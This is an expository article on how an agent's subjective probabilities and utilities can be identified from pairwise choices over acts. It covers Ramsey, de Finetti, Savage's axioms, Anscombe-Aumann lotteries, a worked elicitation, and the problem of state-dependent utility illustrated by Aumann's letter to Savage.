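# Identifying an agent's beliefs and values from pairwise choices over acts

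## What it means to identify beliefs and values from choices

Decision theory explains an agent's choices by what the agent believes about the world and what it values. An observer sees only the agent's behaviour, and the simplest behaviour to record is a choice between two options whose results depend on facts the agent does not know. Since the 1920s, philosophers, statisticians and economists have tried to infer from such choices the agent's probabilities, which measure its beliefs, and its utilities, which measure its values. The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the method in 1926, and the statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In a related practice called revealed preference analysis, economists infer how people decide from their past choices and use the result to forecast their choices in other situations.

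How much an observer can infer about an agent's beliefs and values from its choices depends on which choices they have seen and what they assume about how the agent decides.

### States, consequences, acts and lotteries

A state specifies how every fact the agent is unsure of turns out. A consequence is what the agent receives. An act assigns a consequence to every state, so the chosen act and the actual state together determine what the agent receives. The philosopher Thoma notes that decision theorists since Savage have usually set out such problems in a table. In the table below, the agent is unsure only whether it will rain tomorrow.

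| Act | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | $100 | $0 |
| Bet on dry weather | $0 | $100 |
| Safe payment | $45 | $45 |

A menu is the set of acts available in one decision, and a pairwise choice is a choice from a menu of two. The three acts here allow three pairwise choices.

A lottery is a gamble whose probabilities are given, such as winning $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The bet on rain comes with no given probability, so the agent has to supply its own. Economists call the first case choice under risk and the second choice under uncertainty. An act can combine the two by giving the agent a lottery ticket instead of cash if it rains.

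### Preference, indifference and having no preference

Theorists usually start from weak preference, in which the agent regards one act as at least as good as another, and define the other relations from it. The agent strictly prefers the bet on rain to the bet on dry weather if it weakly prefers the first to the second but not the second to the first. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. If it weakly prefers neither, it has not ranked them, which is different from ranking them equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a plausible example of this last case, since it is doubtful that anyone must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty.

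A single choice does not show whether an agent prefers what it chose. An agent that takes the bet on rain may strictly prefer it, may be indifferent and have picked at random, or may have been unable to compare the bets and have picked only because it had to. Some economists define preference as choice behaviour, so on their definition an agent that is forced to choose always has a preference. Most philosophers instead take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, which means an agent can choose between two acts without having judged how they compare.

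### Expected utility and the scale of utility

The standard rule for ranking acts is expected utility. The agent has one probability P(s) for each state s and one utility u(x) for each consequence x, and it values an act f at

U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over all states. It then chooses the act with the highest U. In the rain table, write p for the probability of rain and set u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1. The bet on rain is worth p, the bet on dry weather is worth 1 − p, and the safe payment is worth u($45).

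A representation is a decision rule together with probabilities and utilities that reproduces a pattern of choices. Even an agent that follows expected utility has more than one representation, because utility has no natural zero or unit. Suppose someone ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one, much as a Fahrenheit reading is 1.8 times the Celsius reading plus 32. A change like this, which multiplies every utility by a positive number and then adds a constant, is called a positive affine rescaling. It changes the expected utility of every act in the same way, so it never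 changes a choice.

Rescaling preserves the ratios of utility differences. On both scales, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and that ratio is a real feature of the agent's preferences. Bangkok's utility of 4 depends on the choice of scale, just as whether a temperature is a number above 30 depends on the units. The observer also can't compare two people's utilities without a further assumption, because both might accept the same lotteries even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the alternatives.

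A transformation of utilities that preserves only the order of the consequences can change which gamble has the higher expected utility. An even chance of utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, while an even chance of 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four consequences in the same order, but the second gamble now averages 5, more than the first. Lotteries are important here because choices between them let the observer measure how far apart the consequences are in utility, as well as their order.

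### Identification and observational equivalence

Two representations are observationally equivalent if they predict the same choices throughout the data. The data identify a quantity if it has the same value in every representation that fits the data. These notions come from statistics. Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, applied them to any hidden mechanism that generates observable data and pointed out that some features of a mechanism may be identifiable even when the whole mechanism is not. For example, choices identify the ratios of utility differences but not utility levels.

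The rain table shows a less benign case. Suppose an agent prefers the safe payment to either bet, and the bet on dry weather to the bet on rain. If it maximises expected utility, then u($45) > 1 − p > p, where p is its probability of rain. Both p = 0.45 with u($45) = 0.6 and p = 0.2 with u($45) = 0.9 satisfy this. The three choices therefore show that the agent thinks rain less likely than dry weather, but not how much less likely. An observer could distinguish these two possibilities by finding the lottery on $100 that the agent considers exactly as good as $45 in hand. Its chance of winning would be 0.6 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. However, no further choice can distinguish two utility scales that differ only by an affine rescaling.

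The conclusion about rain also depends on the assumption of a single probability. Some theories describe an agent's uncertainty by a set of probabilities because the agent's evidence does not determine a single one. An agent might treat 0.3 and 0.6 as equally serious candidates for the chance of rain. The convex hull of a set of probabilities contains its members and all their weighted averages. In this example, it contains every chance of rain from 0.3 to 0.6. With more than two states, it can be a region instead of an interval.

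An agent with this set might instead have utility that rises in proportion to money, so that u($45) = 0.45, and rank each act by its lowest expected utility over the set (a rule known as maxmin expected utility). The lowest expected utility is 0.3 for the bet on rain, 0.4 for the bet on dry weather and 0.45 for the safe payment, so the agent makes the same three choices as before. But it does not hold that rain is less likely than dry weather, since one of its candidate probabilities for rain is 0.6. The choices therefore no longer identify what they did among expected utility maximisers once the observer also allows for this second rule.

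### Existence, uniqueness and psychological truth

Discussions of representation often conflate three claims: that an agent's choices have a representation of some kind, that the representation is the only one in its class, and that its probabilities are the agent's beliefs.

Savage's theorem shows that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, they have an expected utility representation. The theorem also fixes the probability uniquely and the utility up to positive affine rescaling, as Baccelli (2021) states in *Expected Utility in 3D*. But this uniqueness holds only among representations in which a consequence has the same utility in every state. Without that restriction, infinitely many other probabilities fit the same choices. The restriction is therefore subject to Koopmans and Reiersol's warning that a researcher should choose the class of admissible models from prior knowledge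 of the phenomenon, and perhaps for simplicity, but not because the class happens to make the interesting quantity identifiable.

Even if a representation theorem assigns an agent unique probabilities and utilities, these may not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, observe that representing a bank machine as a tireless human teller does not make it one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes as an expected utility maximiser who takes a blow to the head. He wakes with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences, and so his behaviour, are unchanged. The theorem therefore assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

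One can object that no such Holmes is possible, because beliefs and desires could not diverge so far from preferences. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this adds an assumption about psychology that is not part of the theorem. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how plausible the assumption is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede the logical gap and fill it with an inference to the best explanation. If an agent chooses exactly as an expected utility maximiser with certain beliefs would, the simplest account is usually that it has those beliefs. This is a respectable argument, but it relies on considerations other than the choices themselves.

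Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, reaches a similar view by a different route. Preferences that fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, provided the decision rule changes as well. For example, we can replace each probability with its square, so that 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, which no longer add up to one. If the agent then weights utilities by the square roots of these new numbers, every choice stays the same. This may be only a change of notation, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a later draft that builds on Zynda's work, tries to specify when two representations differ only in notation. The case of the injured Holmes is different because his beliefs really have changed.

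Econometricians face the same difficulty with models of the economy. *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure* (Hendry, Lu and Mizon, 2001) distinguishes three questions about a model's parameters: whether they are unique, whether they correspond to reality, and whether they have been interpreted correctly.

### Why an observer would want the beliefs and values

An observer can predict choices between acts they have already seen compared without identifying the agent's beliefs and values. As long as the agent does not change, the record of past choices gives the prediction, and every representation that fits the record gives the same one. The beliefs and values start to matter when the situation changes.

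Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, gives an example from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts the split or refuses it, leaving both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence of a taste for fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, all expected utility maximisers. Each either cares only about its own payoff or maximises the product of the two players' payoffs, a strong form of fairness, and each holds one of three opinions about how the chance of acceptance grows with the offer. Four of the six types offer exactly half. If a proposer believes that the chance of acceptance rises from zero to certainty as the offer rises from nothing to half, it will offer half whether it is selfish or fair.

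If the responder can no longer refuse, the selfish proposer keeps everything and the fair one still gives half, so an observer who had seen only even splits could not predict which would happen.

Separating beliefs from values also helps explain why someone acted. "She offered half because she is fair" and "she offered half because she feared a refusal" explain the same offer differently, and only one is true of a given proposer. The difference matters most when something has gone wrong. A person who leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked may have thought rain unlikely, or may not mind being wet; a better forecast would help only in the first case. Observers can also mistake an error in someone's beliefs for a difference in values. In a model of schooling decisions, Manski found that if young people ignore their own ability when estimating what an education will earn them, a researcher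 who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that they do not care about the earnings at all.

Sometimes the observer wants to use the agent's beliefs and has no interest in the agent's behaviour. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes someone who needs to forecast an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert expects a certain candidate to win, but she thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payoff she could collect after it would matter to her. She will therefore not bet on him, and anyone who infers her forecast from her bets will wrongly conclude that she expects him to lose. The observer could simply ask her, but economists have traditionally preferred bets, partly to make sure that the beliefs they find are ones the agent is ready to act on.

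### Ideal data and real data

The theorems assume far more data than anyone has. Savage's agent has a preference between every two acts, and the acts include every possible assignment of consequences to states. With two states and three possible payments of $0, $45 and $100, there are nine acts and 36 pairs. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion acts and about fifty billion billion pairs. Savage's theorem requires infinitely many states. Nobody could perform many of these acts, such as a stroll that leaves the walker miserably wet in dry weather. Manski calls this setup a thought experiment. Koopmans and Reiersol likewise say that the study of identification starts from hypothetical exact knowledge of what the data would show in the limit, rather than from a finite sample.

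Real data cover only a few pairs of acts and contain errors. The same person may take the safe payment on Monday and the bet on Tuesday without changing their mind about the weather or the money. In much economic work, the researcher sees each person make just one choice and has to assume something about how people resemble each other to infer anyone's utility from these choices. An observer may fail to recover a belief for two reasons. The observer may have too few choices, or too noisy ones, in which case collecting more will narrow the range of possible answers. Or two representations may imply the same choices between all possible acts, in which case more choices of that kind will not help, and the observer needs another kind of evidence or a further assumption.

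## Recovering one probability and one utility from pairwise choices

A single choice reflects both an agent's beliefs and its values. The classical constructions separate them by finding choices in which one of the two cancels out or is already known.

### Ramsey's neutral proposition

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926, but it appeared only in 1931, after his death. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had completed his own theory by April 1928 and published first, as the philosopher Donald Gillies relates in *The subjective theory*.

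Ramsey begins with an ethically neutral proposition, meaning one whose truth makes no difference to the agent in itself. Whether a stranger has an even number of coins in her pocket might be an example. Call the proposition N, and suppose that the agent would rather holiday in Cardiff than in Amsterdam. The observer offers a choice between two gambles: Cardiff if N is true and Amsterdam if it is false, or Amsterdam if N is true and Cardiff if it is false. If the agent is indifferent, and q is its probability for N, then

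q · u(Cardiff) + (1 − q) · u(Amsterdam) = q · u(Amsterdam) + (1 − q) · u(Cardiff),

which rearranges to (2q − 1) · (u(Cardiff) − u(Amsterdam)) = 0. The two utilities differ, so q must be 1/2. The observer now knows one probability without knowing any utility. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, this derivation presupposes that the agent's probabilities for a proposition and its negation add up to one.

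After identifying N, the observer can measure utility. If the agent is indifferent between getting a consequence m for certain and a gamble that pays the best consequence if N is true and the worst if N is false, then m is halfway in utility between the best and worst consequences. Setting the worst at 0 and the best at 1 gives m a utility of 1/2. The observer can then look for a consequence halfway between m and the worst, which has utility 1/4, and continue until the scale is as fine as needed.

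The utility scale in turn measures every other probability. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a consequence with utility 3/8 and a gamble that pays the best consequence if it rains and the worst if it doesn't. The gamble's expected utility equals the probability of rain, so that probability is 3/8.

The method needs a neutral proposition N. For every consequence in the gambles, the agent must be indifferent between getting it with N true and getting it with N false. Philosophers have often questioned whether any such proposition exists. In *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, Elliott calls Ramsey's own theorem somewhat incomplete and proves a replacement that does not use neutral propositions.

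### De Finetti's betting prices

De Finetti read probabilities directly from prices. *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (Cifarelli and Regazzini, 1996) describes a scheme in which a person names a number p for an event, and an opponent then chooses the stake c, which may be positive or negative. The person gains cp − c if the event happens and cp if it does not. If c = $100, the person sells, for $100 times p, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If c = −$100, the person buys the same ticket at the same price. Because the person doesn't know which side of the trade they will be on, they have no reason to name a price above or below what they think the ticket is worth.

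De Finetti called a set of prices coherent if no combination of stakes guarantees the person a loss. Someone who prices rain at 0.3 and dry weather at 0.6 is incoherent, because the opponent can buy both $100 tickets for $90 and collect $100 whatever the weather. De Finetti proved that coherent prices obey the rules of probability: they lie between 0 and 1, a certain event has price 1, and the price of "A or B" is the sum of the two prices when A and B cannot both happen.

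This result concerns only finitely many events at a time. The French mathematician Maurice Fréchet wanted the sum rule to hold for infinite sequences of events too. De Finetti objected that this would prevent anyone from regarding infinitely many exclusive possibilities as about equally probable. The probability in Savage's theorem is likewise additive only over finitely many events.

Coherence alone doesn't determine anyone's beliefs. If rain is the only event priced, any price from 0 to 1 is coherent, and de Finetti also proved that any coherent prices for some events extend to coherent prices for further events. An observer therefore has to find a person's prices by watching them choose, for example between a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and various sums of cash.

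The cash value of a ticket, divided by its prize, equals the agent's probability of winning only if utility rises in proportion to money. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather equally likely, and its utility is the square root of its wealth in dollars. If it has no money, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains gives it an even chance of utilities 10 and 0. The average is 5, which is the utility of $25, so the observer would put the probability of rain at 0.25. If the agent already has $10,000, it values the ticket at $49.94, and the observer's estimate is about 0.499. Small stakes help only if the agent's utility is almost linear over the range of the bet.

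### Savage's axioms

In 1931 de Finetti also published axioms for a qualitative relation, "at least as probable as", which compares events without giving them numbers. Savage built on this work and derived the relation from preferences between acts. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes his system as a culmination of the subjective theory of probability, though Savage preferred the word "personalistic".

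Savage starts with a pair of bets that have the same two prizes. One pays the better prize if event E happens and the worse prize otherwise, and the other does the same for event F. If the agent weakly prefers the bet on E, Savage takes this to mean that the agent regards E as at least as probable as F. The observer doesn't need to know how much the agent prefers the better prize. Savage's seven axioms, P1 to P7, ensure that these comparisons are consistent and fine enough to yield numerical probabilities.

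| Axiom | Condition on the agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | It ranks every two acts, and its ranking is transitive. | A single ordering of all acts |
| P2 | If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, its preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are. | Preferences conditional on an event, and additivity in the ranking of events |
| P3 | It ranks consequences in the same order given any event it does not dismiss as having no chance. | Improving an act's consequences in some states never makes the act worse |
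| P4 | Its ranking of a bet on E and a bet on F is the same for every pair of prizes. | One ranking of events instead of a different one for each prize |
| P5 | It strictly prefers some act to some other act. | Excludes an agent indifferent between everything, whose bets would reveal nothing |
| P6 | If it strictly prefers f to g, it can divide the states into finitely many events so small that putting any one consequence in either act on any one of those events leaves the preference unchanged. | Events small enough to measure others with |
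| P7 | If, given some event, it weakly prefers an act to each consequence that another act could yield there, it weakly prefers the first act to the second given that event; likewise with the preferences reversed. | Extends the result to acts with infinitely many possible consequences |

With P1, Savage's theorem can fail to distinguish indifference between two acts from having no view about how they compare. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) reads Savage's basic relation as "is not preferred to". On that reading, the relation holds in both directions in either case, so the theorem treats both as a tie.

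Much of the derivation relies on P2, the sure-thing principle. Suppose the weather will bring rain, snow or fog. An agent chooses between two acts. One pays $100 only if it rains, the other pays $100 only if it snows, and both pay $45 in fog. Under P2, changing the $45 to $0 or $100 must not reverse the agent's preference, since the change affects both acts equally. It follows that if the agent thinks rain is more probable than snow, it also thinks "rain or fog" is more probable than "snow or fog". A ranking of events must have this property for additive probabilities to represent it. Agents who avoid bets with unknown chances often violate P2.

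### From a ranking of events to numbers

A ranking of a few events does not determine their probabilities. An agent who thinks rain less likely than dry weather, for example, could assign rain any probability below one half. P6 removes this ambiguity by supplying events against which the probabilities of other events can be measured.

Suppose the agent regards all 1,024 possible sequences of ten tosses of a certain coin as equally probable, so it doesn't mind which one it bets on. Exactly one sequence will occur, so each has probability 1/1,024. The observer then offers the agent choices between a bet on rain and a bet on a group of sequences. If the agent prefers betting on rain to betting on any 307 sequences, but prefers betting on 308 sequences to betting on rain, its probability of rain lies between 0.2998 and 0.3008. With twenty tosses there are over a million sequences, and the bounds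 become about a thousand times tighter.

Any probabilities consistent with the agent's ranking must lie within the same bounds, and these bounds shrink to a point, so Savage's ranking of events determines a single probability. The shrinking requires infinitely many states, because each description of the weather must also include the outcomes of as many coin tosses as the observer might want to use.

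The observer recovers utilities after probabilities, as in the proof outline on MIT OpenCourseWare. For a consequence ranked between the worst and the best, the observer can find an event such that the agent is indifferent between getting that consequence for certain and a bet that yields the best consequence if the event occurs and the worst if it doesn't. If the worst has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the utility of the consequence equals the probability of the event.

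According to the encyclopedia article *Savage's subjective expected utility model*, if there are finitely many consequences, P1 to P6 hold if and only if there is an expected utility representation whose probability can be divided as finely as this argument requires. With infinitely many consequences, the theorem also needs P7, which makes P3 redundant.

Recovering a probability from choices does not require the whole theory of expected utility. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (1992), Machina and Schmeidler observe that the classical derivations all used some form of the independence axiom, such as P2. They drop P2 and strengthen P4, and still obtain a unique probability, even for agents who turn each act into a lottery but do not rank lotteries by expected utility.

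### Anscombe and Aumann's lottery tickets

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann found a shorter route by assuming that gambles with given probabilities are available from the start. Savage has to construct the events he uses to measure probability from the agent's own uncertainty. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach* describes an act as a bet on a horse race that pays in roulette tickets instead of cash. The roulette wheel's probabilities are known, but the agent supplies its own for the horses.

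Acts of this kind can be mixed. An even mixture of f and g gives the agent, in each state, a lottery with half the chances it would have had from f and half those it would have had from g. In the modern version of the theory, the central axiom is independence: if the agent prefers f to g, it also prefers a mixture of f with any third act h to the same mixture of g with h. Together with a complete, transitive ranking and a continuity condition, this implies that the agent values an act by adding up one term for each state,

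V(f) = Σ Vₛ(f(s)),

where each Vₛ values lotteries by their average utility in state s.

The terms could still differ arbitrarily between states. A monotonicity axiom prevents this by requiring that an act never becomes worse when its lottery in some state is replaced by one the agent likes better. Every Vₛ must then rank lotteries in the same order, except in states that make no difference to the agent. Two average-utility rules that rank all lotteries alike can differ only by a positive affine rescaling, so each Vₛ equals aₛ · u plus a constant, with the same u throughout. Dividing the weights aₛ by their sum gives numbers that add up to one, which Anscombe and Aumann interpret as the agent's probabilities.

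This argument works with only two states because the roulette wheel provides the fine gradations that Savage had to find among the states. Baccelli notes that theorems close to Savage's also exist for finitely many states without a wheel, but they usually require a rich set of consequences instead.

### A worked elicitation

The lotteries also make the observer's task practical. In the weather bets, u($0) = 0 and u($100) = 1 as before. If the agent is indifferent between a sure $45 and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of $100, then u($45) = 0.6.

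Next, the observer compares the bet that pays $100 if it rains and nothing otherwise with lotteries on $100. If the agent is indifferent when the lottery has a 0.3 chance of winning, the agent's probability of rain is 0.3. The lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare add that this matching chance must not depend on the prizes. The observer can test this by replacing the $100 with $45 in both options. If the agent is no longer indifferent at 0.3, that number cannot be read as the agent's probability of rain.

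These two numbers predict choices that the observer has not yet seen. Consider an act that pays $45 in rain and $100 in dry weather. Its expected utility is

0.3 · 0.6 + 0.7 · 1 = 0.88,

so the agent should find it exactly as good as a 0.88 chance of $100. The reverse act, which pays $100 in rain and $45 in dry weather, is worth 0.3 · 1 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.72. An expected utility maximiser with these beliefs and values would therefore take the first act over a 0.8 chance of $100, but would take that chance over the second act. A different pattern would show that at least one of the assumptions was wrong.

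An observer cannot see directly that an agent is indifferent, but can use a series of pairwise choices to narrow down the point at which the agent's preference switches. The observer begins with a lottery that has a 0.5 chance of winning. If the agent prefers the $45, the utility of $45 is above 0.5, and the next lottery has a 0.75 chance of winning. Each choice halves the interval in which the utility could lie. The table shows how this agent would choose.

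| Choice | Lottery against $45 | Agent takes | Lottery against the bet on rain | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | $45 | 0.5 | Lottery |
| 2 | 0.75 | Lottery | 0.25 | Bet |
| 3 | 0.625 | Lottery | 0.375 | Lottery |
| 4 | 0.5625 | $45 | 0.3125 | Lottery |
| 5 | 0.5938 | $45 | 0.2813 | Bet |
| 6 | 0.6094 | Lottery | 0.2969 | Bet |
| 7 | 0.6016 | Lottery | 0.3047 | Lottery |

Seven choices put u($45) between 0.5938 and 0.6016, and another seven put the probability of rain between 0.2969 and 0.3047. Each interval is 1/128 wide, or about 0.008. Together, the fourteen choices put the value of the act that pays $45 in rain and $100 otherwise between 0.876 and 0.882.

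The saving is much larger in bigger problems, such as the one with ten states, ten consequences and about fifty billion billion pairs of acts. Once the observer knows the best and worst consequences, they need to find only eight utilities and nine probabilities, because the tenth probability follows from the others. At seven choices each, that takes 119 choices. The theory then predicts the agent's preference between any two of the ten billion acts, unless their values are too close for the measurements to separate. The procedure assumes that the agent never answers wrongly, because one mistake early in a series sends every later question to the wrong interval.

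### The uniqueness clause

The theorems of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann have the same uniqueness clause. Suppose that a probability P and a utility u represent the agent's preferences by expected utility. Then a probability Q and a utility v also do so if and only if Q = P and v is a positive affine rescaling of u, meaning v = a·u + b for some numbers a > 0 and b.

The elicitation shows why. Setting the utilities of $0 and $100 to 0 and 1 left no freedom to rescale, and the agent's matches then determined every later number.

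Both the clause and the elicitation depend on the assumption that **a consequence has the same utility in every state**. The bet on rain paid $100 only in rain, whereas the matching lottery could pay it in any weather. The match therefore gives the probability of rain only if $100 is worth as much to the agent in rain as in dry weather.

P3 and P4 do not guarantee this assumption, though they can seem to. P3 requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, and the agent would still do so if every consequence mattered twice as much in rain. P4 would also hold, because the doubling would affect every bet on rain alike. Baccelli adds that stricter axioms of this type would not help, because the assumption cannot be stated in terms of preferences between acts.

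### Acts that nobody could offer

The prizes in the elicitation were sums of money, which an observer can pay whatever the weather. Savage's theory is meant to cover consequences of every kind, and his derivation of utility assumes that each consequence has a constant act, which produces it in every state. Gaifman and Liu (2015) argue in *Context-Dependent Utilities* that this assumption fails even in the examples Savage used to introduce his theory.

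In one of these examples, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first to check it, or throw it away. If the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl produces a six-egg omelette. The theorem therefore requires an act that produces a good six-egg omelette even when the sixth egg is rotten. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn had raised this difficulty in 1970, noting that two states might have no possible consequences in common. He knew of no axiom system that avoided the assumption.

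Savage's second example shows that describing consequences differently does not easily solve the problem. A woman going on a picnic can buy a tennis racquet or a bathing suit, but she doesn't know whether the picnic will be near a court or near water. If the consequences are owning a racquet and owning a bathing suit, an act can produce either one anywhere. But her preference between them then depends on the location, which violates P3. Savage therefore described the consequences in more detail, for example as a refreshing swim with friends. These consequences satisfy P3, but no act can produce a refreshing swim where there is no water. As an observer adds detail to a consequence to keep its value constant, there are fewer states in which anyone could receive it.

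The theorem needs only preferences, and an agent may have preferences about things that cannot happen, since people do form views about imaginary options. But an observer who works from choices cannot see the agent act on such a preference, and has to rely on what the agent claims it would choose. The mathematician Ethan Bolker, quoted in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, thought it unreasonable even to ask people for preferences about events they feel cannot occur.

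Another reply is to replace each awkward consequence with a sum of money that the agent values equally. The cook might consider some amount as good as a six-egg omelette, and an observer could pay him that amount whether or not the egg was rotten. Gaifman and Liu doubt that this equivalence means much to someone whose task is to finish an omelette. They also object that using money gives up the main attraction of Savage's system, its ability to evaluate consequences other than money and goods. This second objection matters less if the observer only wants the agent's probabilities.

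Gaifman and Liu's own solution keeps only two constant acts, one better than the other. These are enough to derive a unique probability from P1–P6, because every bet can use the same pair of prizes. The observer then measures the utility of any other consequence only in the states where it can occur.

Suppose the two constant acts pay $100 and nothing, and the cook gives the egg a 0.8 chance of being good. Another act gives him a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and nothing otherwise. If he finds this act as good as a bet that he thinks has a 0.4 chance of paying $100, then the omelette's utility, given that the egg is good, is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. This calculation doesn't require an act that gives him a six-egg omelette when the egg is rotten.

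The solution covers acts with finitely many consequences, and Gaifman and Liu argue that human decisions rarely call for more. Its main drawback is that the utility of a consequence now depends on the event in which the agent receives it. Two acts that give the same consequences with the same probabilities may therefore differ in value, because the agent may receive those consequences in different events. The derived probability depends on the two constant acts, which must still have the same value in every state. The solution therefore still needs Savage's assumption about utility, but only for two consequences.

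A more radical reply stops treating acts as functions from states to consequences. In Bolker and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains and I have an umbrella". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* explains that the theory needs only propositions built with logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", and can leave out any that the agent considers impossible.

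This removes the impossible acts, but it also weakens the uniqueness clause. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a desirability of −0.7, and gives dry weather a desirability of 0.3, so that the probability-weighted average is 0. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + c times its desirability, for some number c, and divide its desirability by the same factor. As long as the factor is positive for every proposition, the new numbers obey all the rules of the theory and rank every proposition as before. With c = 0.5, the probability of rain falls from 0.3 to 0.195. The theory excludes all such changes and determines a single probability only if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit.

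## Why the same choices fit many probabilities when utility depends on the state

Once an observer drops the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state, an agent's choices fit almost any probability.

### Trading probability against utility

As before, u($0) = 0, u($45) = 0.6 and u($100) = 1. Suppose Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5, and her utility for money is u in both rain and dry weather. Ben gives rain a probability of 0.8, and he spends his money on outings, so any sum is worth four times as much to him on a dry day. His utility is 0.625u in rain and 2.5u in dry weather.

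| Act | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| $100 in rain, nothing in dry weather | 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5 | 0.8 · 0.625 + 0.2 · 0 = 0.5 |
| $45 in any weather | 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.6 | 0.8 · 0.375 + 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.6 |
| $45 in rain, $100 in dry weather | 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 · 0.375 + 0.2 · 2.5 = 0.8 |

Ann and Ben assign each act the same expected utility because Ben's probability of rain is 1.6 times Ann's, while his utility in rain is hers divided by 1.6. The same relation holds in dry weather, with a factor of 0.4. They therefore make the same choice between any two acts, and an observer who assumes that utility does not depend on the weather will conclude that both give rain a probability of 0.5.

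The general recipe starts from an agent with probability P and utility u. Choose any positive number a(s) for each state s, and let N be the sum of a(s) · P(s) over all states. Now define

Q(s) = a(s) · P(s) / N  and  vₛ(x) = N · u(x) / a(s).

The Q(s) are positive wherever the P(s) are, and they add up to one. In every state Q(s) · vₛ(x) = P(s) · u(x), so every act keeps its expected utility. N multiplies all the utilities alike, so leaving it out changes no choice. We can also add a different constant to the utilities in each state, since this changes the expected utility of every act by the same amount.

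Baccelli reverses the procedure by choosing the probability first. Any Q that gives every state a positive probability, combined with the utilities vₛ(x) = (P(s)/Q(s)) · u(x), represents the same preferences as P and u. For a fixed, finite list of states that all matter to the agents, an observer could therefore attribute the same probabilities, say 1/n for each of n states, to everyone who satisfies Savage's axioms. The observer would then explain all the differences in their behaviour as differences in what they want.

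Lotteries with given probabilities do not help distinguish Ann's beliefs from Ben's. A 0.6 chance of $100, paid whatever the weather, is worth 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.6 to Ann and 0.8 · 0.375 + 0.2 · 1.5 = 0.6 to Ben, so both find it as good as a sure $45.

New evidence does not make Ann's and Ben's choices differ. Suppose they hear a forecast that is twice as likely to come before rain as before dry weather. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, Ann's probability of rain rises to 2/3 and Ben's to 8/9. For Ann, $100 in rain now contributes 2/3 to the value of an act and $100 in dry weather contributes 1/3. For Ben, the contributions are 8/9 · 0.625 = 5/9 and 1/9 · 2.5 = 5/18. For both of them, a prize in rain counts twice as much as the same prize in dry weather, so they still choose alike. Karni (2007), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation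 of Beliefs*, proves that this holds for any evidence. The survey *State-dependent utility and decision theory* concludes that choices do not identify probabilities in "games against nature", where the agent has no influence on the state.

### Aumann's letter to Savage

Ben and Ann have the same preferences, so Ben satisfies every one of Savage's axioms that Ann does. But Savage's definition of "at least as probable" misstates Ben's beliefs. He is indifferent between a $100 bet on rain and a $100 bet on dry weather, so by that definition he considers rain and dry weather equally probable. He actually thinks rain is four times as likely, and the prize is worth a quarter as much to him if it rains.

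Robert Aumann raised the difficulty in a letter to Savage, which Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). In his example, a man's wife is gravely ill and must have an operation that will either cure or kill her. The man can bet on the outcome, but money will have a different value to him if she dies.

How much this misleads an observer depends on how the man would react to her death. Baccelli calls him Mr. Smith and works out four versions of the case. In all four, the utility of x dollars is x if the operation succeeds.

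| Mr. Smith if his wife dies | Utility of x dollars then | His probability of success | What the observer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes more cautious | √x | 1/2 | P4 fails |
| Renounces worldly goods | −x | 2/3 | P3 fails |
| Enjoys everything half as much | x/2 | 1/2 | All axioms hold; probability of success appears to be 2/3 |
| Cares about nothing | The same for every x | 1/2 | All axioms hold; success appears certain |

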